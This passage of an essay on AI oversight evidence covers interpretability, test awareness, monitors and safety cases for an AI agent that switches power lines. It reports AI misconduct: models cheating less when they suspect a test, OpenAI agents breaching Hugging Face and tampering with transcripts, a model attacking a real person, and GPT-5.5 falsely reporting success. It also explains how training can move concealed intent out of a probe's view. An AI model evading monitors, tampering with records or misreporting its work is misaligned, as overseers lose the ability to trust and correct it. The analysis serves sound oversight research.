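| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counted every transcript in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The new standard is stricter, and the result is more worrying. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

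An outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, then added a line to the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and its author calls the results very tentative.

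If awareness had the same effect in an audit where it shaped 43 per cent of runs, the audit would show a cheating rate of about

0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 34% ≈ 22%

for a model that cheats in 34 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing. The true correction could be much smaller or larger, but a reader of the card needs some estimate of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk as low, so the gap need not overturn the conclusion.

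Steering could supply the estimate, as in the earlier experiment where suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of a test made it behave worse. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has since studied the effect of suppressing such representations in Mythos Preview. Worse behaviour in these experiments is informative if suppressing random features doesn't have the same effect. If behaviour stays the same, suspicion of a test may not affect how the model behaves, or the researchers may have missed some of the relevant representations.

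### Revealing a fault and ruling one out

The same tool can be good at revealing faults and poor at ruling them out. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden fault, such as concealing its own switching errors. A tool detects this kind of fault in 40 per cent of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 1 per cent of those that don't. If the tool reports the fault, the chance that the agent has it rises to

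(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 82%

If it reports nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 6%

The 40 per cent is close to the average detection rate of Szablewski and colleagues' activation-reading tool. The tool detected 11 per cent of quirks blended into normal training. At that rate, a clean result would reduce the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 9. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the tool would have to detect 91 per cent of such faults.

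A report of a fault also gives people something to check. If a concealment feature is active while the agent drafts a plan, an engineer can read the plan, look for a concealed error and perhaps reproduce it. This check matters because false alarms can be common, as they were in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. A clean result gives the engineer nothing similar to check, so its value depends almost entirely on how often the tool has detected similar faults before. No one knows that rate for faults that nobody planted.

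The manager can therefore return the agent to Tier 2 the same day if the developer reports signs of concealment during switching tasks, and investigate afterwards. If the developer reports no such signs, the manager should ask which faults the same tools have caught, how many they missed, and how the developer planted those faults. Without those answers, the clean result is not a reason to let the agent disconnect anyone.

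## Where evidence from a model's internals falls short

A developer could answer those questions well and still be wrong about the agent. The developer's tools may explain only part of what the model does, or produce a plausible but false explanation. Researchers have replies to these problems, some of them good, but they disagree about how reliable the tools can become.

### How much the explanations leave out

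An attribution graph is one of the most detailed explanations available for a large language model. To make one for a single prompt, researchers replace part of the model with an approximation built from features and work out how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer. If an engineer asks the agent which switch isolates line 14, the graph might show a feature for line 14 activating one for upstream switches, which raises the score of the right switch. The approximation's errors go into error terms, which affect the answer but have no label.

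Researchers have reproduced attribution graphs on several models, but the graphs explain only a minority of prompts, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights, July 25*. Smaller circuits typically account for only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

Even a much higher percentage could hide a dangerous fault. Suppose the agent's score for opening a certain switch has a variance of 1 in ordinary use, and a hidden fault adds 10 to the score once in 10,000 plans. The fault adds only about

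(1/10,000) × 10² = 0.01

to the variance. An explanation that ignores the fault completely can therefore account for 99 per cent of the variance. Yet when the fault occurs, it is ten times the size of the usual variation and will probably decide what the agent does. At 20,000 plans a year, that would happen about twice a year.

Researchers are less likely to be able to explain every step of a long task than of a short one. If they can explain 80 per cent of the agent's individual steps, and the unexplained steps fall at random, they can explain all of a twelve-step switching plan only about 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹²).

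Gaps in an explanation of the model matter less when the question is narrow. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent registered the crew on line 14 can ignore most of what the model computes. The answer might be enough to investigate one bad plan, but it can't support a claim that the agent has no dangerous faults, because those faults could be in the part that hasn't been explained.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

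An untrained network can still yield convincing features. A language model with random weights can't answer a question, but it still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so its activations for "crew" differ from its activations for "substation". If each list has 4,000 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, on a scale where 1 means identical. A sparse autoencoder could separate directions like these and find a clean feature for "crew". Every passage that activated the feature would mention a crew, so a researcher would label it "crew". The label would describe the text correctly but would give no evidence that the network uses the information to decide anything.

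Researchers can control for this by running the whole procedure, including the labelling, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights. Suppose the labels correctly predict whether a feature is active in 85 per cent of passages for the trained model and 75 per cent for the random copy, and that guessing would be right in 50 per cent. Then 25 of the trained model's 35 percentage points above guessing could come from the text alone.

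Another control is to alter the model. If engineers disable the part of the agent that supposedly checks for crews, the tool should stop reporting that the agent checks for them. If the report doesn't change, it is probably based on the network diagram rather than the agent's computation. The manager can ask for both controls without knowing how the tool works.

The danger is greater with tools that explain activations in sentences, because a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything. One example is the activation oracles from Szablewski and colleagues' study, which answer questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an early test in which the oracles had to recover a word that a model was hiding. They recovered 21 per cent of the words, a big improvement on the 4 per cent recovered by the best earlier interpretability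 method. But if an oracle always names a word, it is wrong almost four times out of five, and its wrong answers may look the same as its right ones.

Those oracles had learned to read activations from a clean version of the model. In August 2026, a group that included Szablewski found that oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model to learn from. Developers of frontier models often don't have such a base model.

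Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, because their training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. One copy of the model writes the descriptions and another reads them, and the two could in principle develop a private code in which an odd choice of adjective carries information even though the sentence is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can point to evidence that the tool works. The descriptions became more informative during training on three different models. On an auditing benchmark, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it, and they could find a planted fault even without access to the faulty model's training data. This result is much better evidence than a description that sounds right, because the researchers knew what the fault was. It justifies using the descriptions as leads to check by other means.

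### When simpler tools do better

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes on practical tasks. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). This casts doubt on a method that Grosse's safety case had relied on a year earlier.

An autoencoder starts with a disadvantage on such tasks because it discards information. Call the real activations *x*, the rebuilt ones *x̂* and the difference *r*. A probe with direction *w* then computes

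*w* · *x* = *w* · *x̂* + *w* · *r*

A probe that reads the rebuilt activations gets only the first term. For example, suppose that a crew on the line raises *w* · *x* by 1, that random variation has a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the probe raises an alarm above the halfway point. It will be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. If the autoencoder preserves only 0.6 of that rise and all of the random variation, the error rate is about 23 per cent. (The figures are illustrative.)

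An autoencoder's training also rewards it for rebuilding activations, whether or not any of its features corresponds to a crew.

Supporters of autoencoders can reply that a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using an autoencoder to study a misaligned model. The researchers collected 35 pairs of responses, each with an acceptable and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. They selected the 100 features whose contributions differed most between the two kinds of answer. Many of these features were associated with words such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "hacker". They then tested separately whether each feature caused misaligned behaviour.

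Nobody had to list these concepts in advance, which is an advantage over a probe. But the researchers already knew that the model was misaligned and had examples of its bad answers, so the method is better suited to explaining a fault than to detecting one. AuditBench tested the search for unknown faults more directly, and the best tools in that test didn't use the model's internals.

Sometimes the most useful tool is one that reads what a model writes, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a monitor for this reasoning but was not running it on that work. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

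OpenAI has an interest in believing that a tool it already owns would have worked, but a manager who can read the agent's written reasoning should still have someone or something read it before paying for research on its activations. An internal monitor is worth adding only if it catches problems that the cheaper text monitor misses. Suppose the text monitor catches 80 per cent of attempts to bypass an interlock and the internal monitor catches 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they catch 88 per cent. If the internal monitor catches only the most blatant attempts, which the text monitor also catches, the total stays at 80 per cent.

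### Why a measure weakens once training rewards it

A developer whose probe detects concealment may be tempted to train the model until the probe stops detecting it. Let *w* be the probe's direction and *d* the direction in which the model represents an intent to conceal something, both of length 1. If *w* · *d* is 0.9, the probe detects the intent easily. Suppose the developer then adds a training penalty for high probe readings.

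Training can reduce the penalty by removing the intent. It can also leave the intent in place and move it to a direction at right angles to the probe:

*d*′ = *d* − (*w* · *d*)*w*

The probe's reading for *d*′ is zero. The length of *d*′ is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so the model must make the signal about 2.3 times as strong to preserve its size. Training adjusts the later layers at the same time, so they can learn to read *d*′ as easily as they read *d*. Becoming honest doesn't reduce the penalty any more than this change of direction does. If concealment also earns the model better marks, perhaps by hiding mistakes from a grader, changing direction scores better in training than honesty because it preserves those marks, so training can favour it even if the model has no plan to evade the probe.

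A measure can also lose value even when it isn't part of the training objective. Say a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 20 of which have a hidden fault. The developer's monitor catches 80 per cent of the faulty versions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Of the 80 versions that pass, 4 (5 per cent) are faulty.

Suppose the developer now retrains the 20 flagged versions until they pass. Sixteen of them are faulty, and the retraining removes the fault from 8 but only hides it in the other 8. All 100 versions now pass, and 12 are faulty. That is fewer faulty versions than before, but the chance that a passing version is faulty has risen from 5 to 12 per cent, and the monitor can no longer help find the 12.

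The Hugging Face incident, which METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI, provides related evidence about written records. According to Henry's summary of METR's findings, the agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched how to spoof, edit or delete them. METR found successful spoofing in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, but could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. The incident shows that agents may tamper with a record merely because they expect someone to score it. It doesn't show that models can evade a probe, since an agent can edit a text file far more easily than its own activations.

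The developer's best defence is to reserve some measures and not use them in training or in choosing which version to keep. This works only if the developer rarely consults them. A developer that revises the training every time a reserved measure gives a bad result is still training on that measure, only more slowly. The developer can also fit a new probe after training, which might find *d*′. But this requires examples of concealment, and the model may have learned not to show any. The manager should ask which measures the developer used during training and give those little weight as evidence of safety.

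Keeping the measures separate does not remove the problem entirely, because theory allows a model to have hidden behaviour that inspection cannot find.

### From the model to the agent

An explanation of a model's mechanism covers how it turns an input into an output. An agent's inputs depend heavily on what it did earlier, because at each step

next input = current input + the model's output + the tool's reply

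An engineer who wants to predict the agent's thirtieth action has to know both the mechanism and what the tools will return before then. If a tool can give 20 relevantly different replies at each step, thirty steps allow 20³⁰ histories, or about 10³⁹. A good explanation could cover many of these histories at once, but somebody has to show that it does.

An agent with a sound mechanism can still be dangerous if it relies on outdated memory. For example, an agent that operates power lines notes on Tuesday that line 14 is clear. A crew goes back to the line on Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent reads its note and closes the switch. The developer had explained correctly that the agent checks its notes for crews before it plans, but the accident happened because the note was out of date.

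Other agents can have the same effect. Suppose one agent moves load from line 1 to line 2 whenever line 1 is above 90 per cent of its limit, and a neighbouring district's agent moves load from line 2 to line 1 whenever line 2 is above 90 per cent. Each does what its developer predicted, but on a busy evening they could pass the same load back and forth until a switch wears out or a protection system disconnects both lines.

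The replay of the Mythos 5 incident showed a similar gap within one model. When asked, the model said that the person it was attacking was real, but it kept attacking them. A researcher who had found that the model represented the person as real might have predicted that it would hold back. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as part of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasons could make monitoring harder.

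Anthropic recognises part of the problem in its August 2026 risk report, which distinguishes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from misalignment that affects a model everywhere. One limitation it lists is that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. An audit of short conversations could easily miss a fault that appears only after six hours of failed tool calls.

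By the end of 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind had reported that most current methods work poorly on agents, complicated settings and long written reasoning. Henry quotes this to help explain why nobody appears to have examined the model's internals in the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

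Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read it. He is partly right, since a probe can run on every token of a long task as well as on a short prompt, and anyone with the model and the exact transcript can recompute the activations later. The manager can therefore ask for a contract that requires the developer to preserve the model version in use, and the operator can store the transcripts where the agent can't edit them. This won't help when two agents pass load back and forth, so the operator has to test the whole arrangement in that case.

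### Amodei, Nanda and Lindsey

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay for making interpretability good enough by 2027 to find most problems in a model. Neel Nanda, whose team works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deception but should be one of several safeguards.

A tool might find 90 per cent of a model's problems, including biases, bad habits and exploitation of graders, but miss the few cases in which the model conceals something. Amodei would then have reached his goal, and Nanda would still be right. Finding most problems would greatly help the network operator improve the agent. But the case for letting the agent disconnect customers has to cover the problems the tool misses, so Nanda's claim matters more for that decision.

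*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nanda's team accordingly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, prefers those that suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment. Nanda starts a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That work helped researchers assess whether the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, and they didn't have to explain the whole model to do it.

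A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

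One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's output and written reasoning may become less informative as more of its thinking happens internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the cheap monitor that might have caught the Hugging Face breach will catch less, and developers will need internal monitoring even if it isn't very good.

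Evidence from a model's internals is not currently good enough to rely on. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Anthropic's interpretability update, Anthropic does not consider its methods reliable enough to be the main defence, though they can catch things that other monitoring misses. The commentary also mentions early progress in using AI agents to locate the parts of a model involved in alignment problems.

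Amodei's company has therefore adopted much of Nanda's approach in practice. It has not given up Amodei's goal, since a team can find most problems without a full account of the model, and the new focus might even help it reach that goal sooner. The 6 to 18 months run from June 2027 to June 2028, so results in time for the 2027 target would have to come early in that period. A manager who has to decide before then should assume internal monitoring is an extra safeguard.

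### The claim about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk from misalignment. It argued in part that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment, meaning the consistent pursuit of dangerous goals. Redwood Research criticises this claim.

Redwood did not think the decision to deploy depended on the assessment. It considers assessments not yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone considers the results. A calculation shows why someone who accepts this might still care whether the assessment works. Suppose an assessment gives no false alarms and finds nothing.

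| Chance of misalignment before the assessment | Chance afterwards if it catches 90% of such models | Chance afterwards if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 15% |

In the first row, the model probably isn't misaligned whichever detection rate is right. In the second, the decision could depend on the detection rate. The percentages are invented, but developers that expect to build more dangerous models will eventually face a case like the second row, and being used to trusting the assessment won't help them decide.

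In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with fairly simple strategies if it arrived at them during training without anyone noticing, and he thinks a test on a model organism confirmed this. He is still confident that Mythos Preview was what Anthropic thought it was. His position is reasonable, but his confidence can't come only from tests that he thinks a misaligned model could pass.

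Anthropic's own record gives another reason, because the 24-hour review before internal use missed the model's most worrying behaviour, which was reckless conduct on difficult tasks. This evidence is mixed, however, because the same review might still have caught consistently dangerous goals, which would affect the model's behaviour in more places.

An outside review of Anthropic's later risk report doesn't settle the question either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report and describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument by reading it, but to measure a detection rate they would have to run the assessment on models with known faults.

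### What would show each side right

Outside researchers could run such a test by preparing 30 misaligned models by several different methods, training some of them to pass Anthropic's assessment, and mixing them with sound models. Anthropic's staff would assess the models without knowing which were which. If they caught all 30 with few false alarms, the rule of three would put their miss rate for models like these below 10 per cent, and Anthropic's claim would look much stronger. If several misaligned models passed, Redwood would be right to doubt the claim. Either result would apply only loosely to faults that nobody planted.

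Amodei's goal requires evidence about natural faults, which developers could collect with sealed lists. Before each release, the developer would list every problem its interpretability tools had found and give the list to an outside body. A year later, that body would compare the list with the problems that users, monitors and investigators had found by other means. If 9 of 20 such problems were on the list, the tools' estimated detection rate would be 45 per cent.

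That estimate is probably too high, because both methods tend to find the easy problems. But a rate well above half over several releases would be good evidence that Amodei's goal was achievable. If the rate stayed low through 2027, or the lists mainly contained problems that ordinary tests had already found, he would have been too optimistic.

Nanda's claim is harder to test because the comparison leaves out any deception that nobody discovers. The best available evidence would come from blind audits of models that conceal their faults in ways the auditors haven't practised on. He would be right if the tools kept missing many of these models but still caught some that other safeguards missed. He would be wrong about deception if auditors caught nearly all of them, including models trained against the auditors' own tools. The manager would then have a much better reason to accept a clean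 result.

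## Checking the argument and the people who rely on it

The manager's evidence about the agent will probably come as a safety case, and somebody has to judge whether its argument is sound. Engineers used to treat a good safety case as a sign that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A language model can now produce eighty pages of numbered claims and residual risks in an afternoon. The operator's engineers could sign such a document, and the manager could approve it, when none of them can explain what stops the agent from energising a line with a crew on it.

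In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues blame this problem on pressure to move quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and on the use of AI to write the documents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that would update a safety case automatically after each round of design or testing. This would keep the document current, but an argument that the manager approved last month could change without anybody thinking it through again.

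### What the manager has to understand

Barrett and colleagues list four objects that a decision-maker has to understand. If the operator is considering Tier 3 authority for the agent in one rural district, they are:

- **The safety justification:** the claims, argument and evidence, such as the claim that a controller can reverse a bad choice within two minutes.
- **The system in its context:** the agent, the interlocks, the accounts and files the agent can reach, the control room, and whatever the case leaves outside its boundary.
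- **The decision:** what the extra authority is for, and who suffers if it goes wrong.
- **The choice of this decision over others:** why the operator wants to extend the agent's authority when it could hire two more controllers.

A manager who fully understands the argument, the system and the decision may still be answering the wrong question, because adding two more controllers might have solved the problem at less risk. Barrett and colleagues therefore require the manager to pass a check on the choice of decision before the rest counts.

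Even if the case relies mainly on interlocks and hardly needs an explanation of the model, the manager has to understand the interlocks.

### The Understanding Basis

Domain experts first turn the safety case into an Understanding Basis by adding a written justification that the understanding it records is good enough for the decision. They check that the argument is coherent, meaning that its conclusion follows and that it survives a deliberate search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. They also check that every claim ultimately rests on evidence and that somebody knows where the evidence came from.

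The experts then have to find each simplification in the case and decide whether it is true enough for this decision. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for statements that are literally untrue but make something easier to understand. For example, electrical engineers usually draw the three wires of a circuit as a single line, which makes it much easier to see what each switch isolates. The drawing is true enough for planning a repair while the three wires carry similar loads, but not when one has snapped.

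Finally, they compare the case with outside sources and explain any surprising differences. This helps because an argument can be coherent merely because its writers left out awkward facts, a problem Barrett and colleagues call pathological coherence. One of their questions for detecting it is whether the case is coherent only because somebody narrowed the boundary of the system. A language model can easily make a document consistent, so smooth prose is not evidence that the case is complete.

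### The Personal Understanding Statement

The manager then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top claim is that the manager understands enough to make this decision. To support the claim, the manager has to demonstrate five abilities for each of the four objects. The tests for the safety justification might look like this.

| Ability | What the manager has to do | Possible test |
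|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Say which drills support the two-minute limit |
| Explain | Put the argument into plain words | Tell a line crew why the agent can't energise their line |
| Predict | Say how the case would change if conditions did | Say what happens to the two-minute limit with one controller on a night shift |
| Challenge | Find ways the argument could fail | Find the flaw in a plausible AI-written summary |
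| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | List the evidence needed to include storms |

Barrett and colleagues deliberately make this difficult. They suggest having the decision-maker defend the case without AI assistance. They expect the ability to predict to be especially important, and they are probably right, because someone who has memorised the document could explain it well but would struggle to make predictions about a night shift that isn't in it.

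No manager can reconstruct every part of a large safety case, so for each part they claim either direct grasp, meaning they can explain and defend it themselves, or warranted deference. Deference is warranted if the manager knows what the part contributes to the argument and can give good reasons for trusting the people who produced it. "She is our protection engineer" is a weak reason compared with "She has commissioned forty of these interlocks, and a colleague repeated her tests."

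Deference can also form a chain. A chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of these three acts of trust has a 90 per cent chance of being well placed, independently of the others, the chance that all three are well placed is only about 73 per cent (0.9³). Barrett and colleagues leave open how a decision-maker should justify this kind of trust. Such trust would be worthless if the engineers had approved an AI's draft without understanding it, because everyone in the chain would then be trusting the AI.

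### One entry in the register

The statement includes a register of what the manager does not understand. Each entry records how well the manager understands the item and, separately, whether the decision depends on understanding it. Here is one for the network operator's agent.

| Item | Manager's grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the interlocks know where crews are working | Partial | Yes | Find out before deciding |

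The manager knows that the interlocks run on their own computers but doesn't know where the interlocks get their list of lines under repair. Crews could die if the list is wrong, so the manager can't record this gap as harmless. Barrett and colleagues allow three responses to such a gap: closing it, deferring to somebody with a stated justification, or not making the decision.

The manager asks the protection engineer, who finds that the interlocks read the operator's work register. The agent can edit that register because it closes finished jobs. If it closed a job too early, the interlocks would stop protecting the crew. The safety case had wrongly described the interlocks as separate from the agent. The operator removes the agent's access to the register, the engineer confirms that the agent can no longer change it, and the manager updates the entry.

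Other gaps can remain unresolved. For example, the manager may not know why the agent prefers to isolate a line from the upstream end first. This hardly affects the decision at Tier 3, because the interlocks protect the crews and a controller can reverse a poor choice. It might affect the decision at Tier 4, so the manager has to review the register again before extending the agent's authority.

Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to record any unease they can't explain and then look for its cause. If the unease remains after the search, it counts as a defeater. An experienced manager could sense that something is missing from a case long before working out what it is.

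### The RobotCorp trial

A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the method's developer. They played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team focused on the risk of scheming, where the agent covertly pursues goals the company doesn't share.

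They hoped to reuse a safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. But that case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. They also took the case's threshold for severe harm to be above a billion dollars, whereas RobotCorp's limit was ten million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give customers component safety cases, stating the conditions for safe use, the known ways the model fails, and test results that customers can use in their own arguments. They say frontier developers don't currently provide these. The network operator could still ask for the same information in its contract.

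The team then wrote its own case, which added physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. It also required reviewers to read the code before seeing the agent's explanation of a change. The team found 18 defeaters, or reasons the case might fail, including the possibility that the agent acts faster than its overseers can respond. A comparison with British guidance on human insiders showed that the case left out the risk of an AI manipulating employees.

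The draft's top claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, though nobody had derived that figure. The draft allowed 1 in 40,000 for scheming and assigned all of it to harm through the robots' software, leaving nothing for harm the agent might cause by acting directly on the company's systems. The team noted that they had not yet set this split. A decision-maker would probably catch such a gap if they had to trace the numbers, but not if they read only the summary.

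The team eventually changed the decision from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more work on the controls and evidence. This was the best result of the trial, because an ordinary review might have kept improving a case that could not succeed. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write.

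The team designed tests of the decision-makers' understanding but never had anyone take them, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions, or whether managers could pass after a chatbot coached them for an evening. A trial could give managers twenty safety cases, ten with a fatal flaw, and compare how often those who passed the tests and those who failed approve the flawed cases. Until someone runs such a trial, the register is the most useful part of the method, because it can reveal a dangerous gap even if the tests measure nothing useful.

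### What safety engineers object to

Engineers from established safety fields have a more basic complaint about safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that supporters justify these cases by their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The track record in those industries doesn't support AI safety cases if AI developers adopt the name without the methods.

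Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to the timing of AI safety cases. In industries that already use safety cases, engineers begin one when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment, when the developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when someone tested it.

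They also find too little systematic risk assessment behind the arguments. Safety engineers normally identify the hazards, assess and control each one, and base the argument on the results. The RobotCorp team was surprised that Google DeepMind's case had not first set out every route to harm. Some cases are also poorly structured. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues warn that such habits could lead to "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

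Lee and colleagues explain why the old methods don't transfer easily. Traditional safety cases assume a stable design and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may update the model in ways the customer doesn't control. The list of hazards is therefore likely to be incomplete, but it is still worth writing. The network operator can start it on the day engineers first connect the agent to a copy of the control system, and add to it after every surprise.

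### Misleading assessments without sabotage

AI developers increasingly use models to do safety research as well as to write it up. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the results could be badly misleading even if no model sabotages the work or tries to deceive anyone.

In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other tasks, such as deciding how far experimental results from a small model apply to a much larger one, have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that people don't notice.

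An agent may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model under test can read it. Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully. In other sciences, later work usually corrects such mistakes, but here a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone found them.

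Correct studies can also mislead if they share an assumption, as the four arguments in Anthropic's August risk report might. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies find no sign of it. Each study would always clear a model that isn't scheming, and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent.

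Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every time. The odds of scheming are then

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

which is a chance of about 2.5 per cent, roughly a hundred times as high. Ninety more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, because the 0.1 stays in the formula. (The figures are illustrative.) One study that didn't need the theory would help more.

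Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples when it was given impossible coding tasks. But people caught those errors, and nobody has measured how many subtler ones get through. The paper proposes an experiment in which one team hides errors in a set of research papers and another team uses AI to help find them.

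The same problem can arise in a small organisation. If one copy of a model drafts the operator's safety case and another copy reviews it, both may miss the same flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence. The operator's engineers would do better to work through the three or four most important claims themselves than to skim all eighty pages.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can catch errors that the developer's staff missed or had reasons to overlook. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

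METR had much more access for the assessment it published in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

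The review also revealed that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's policy was a doubling. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already, which readers of the public version could not have worked out.

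But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

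In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the public has to defer to METR, and people disagree about whether that deference is warranted. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts that the redactions were necessary for it to happen, but suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

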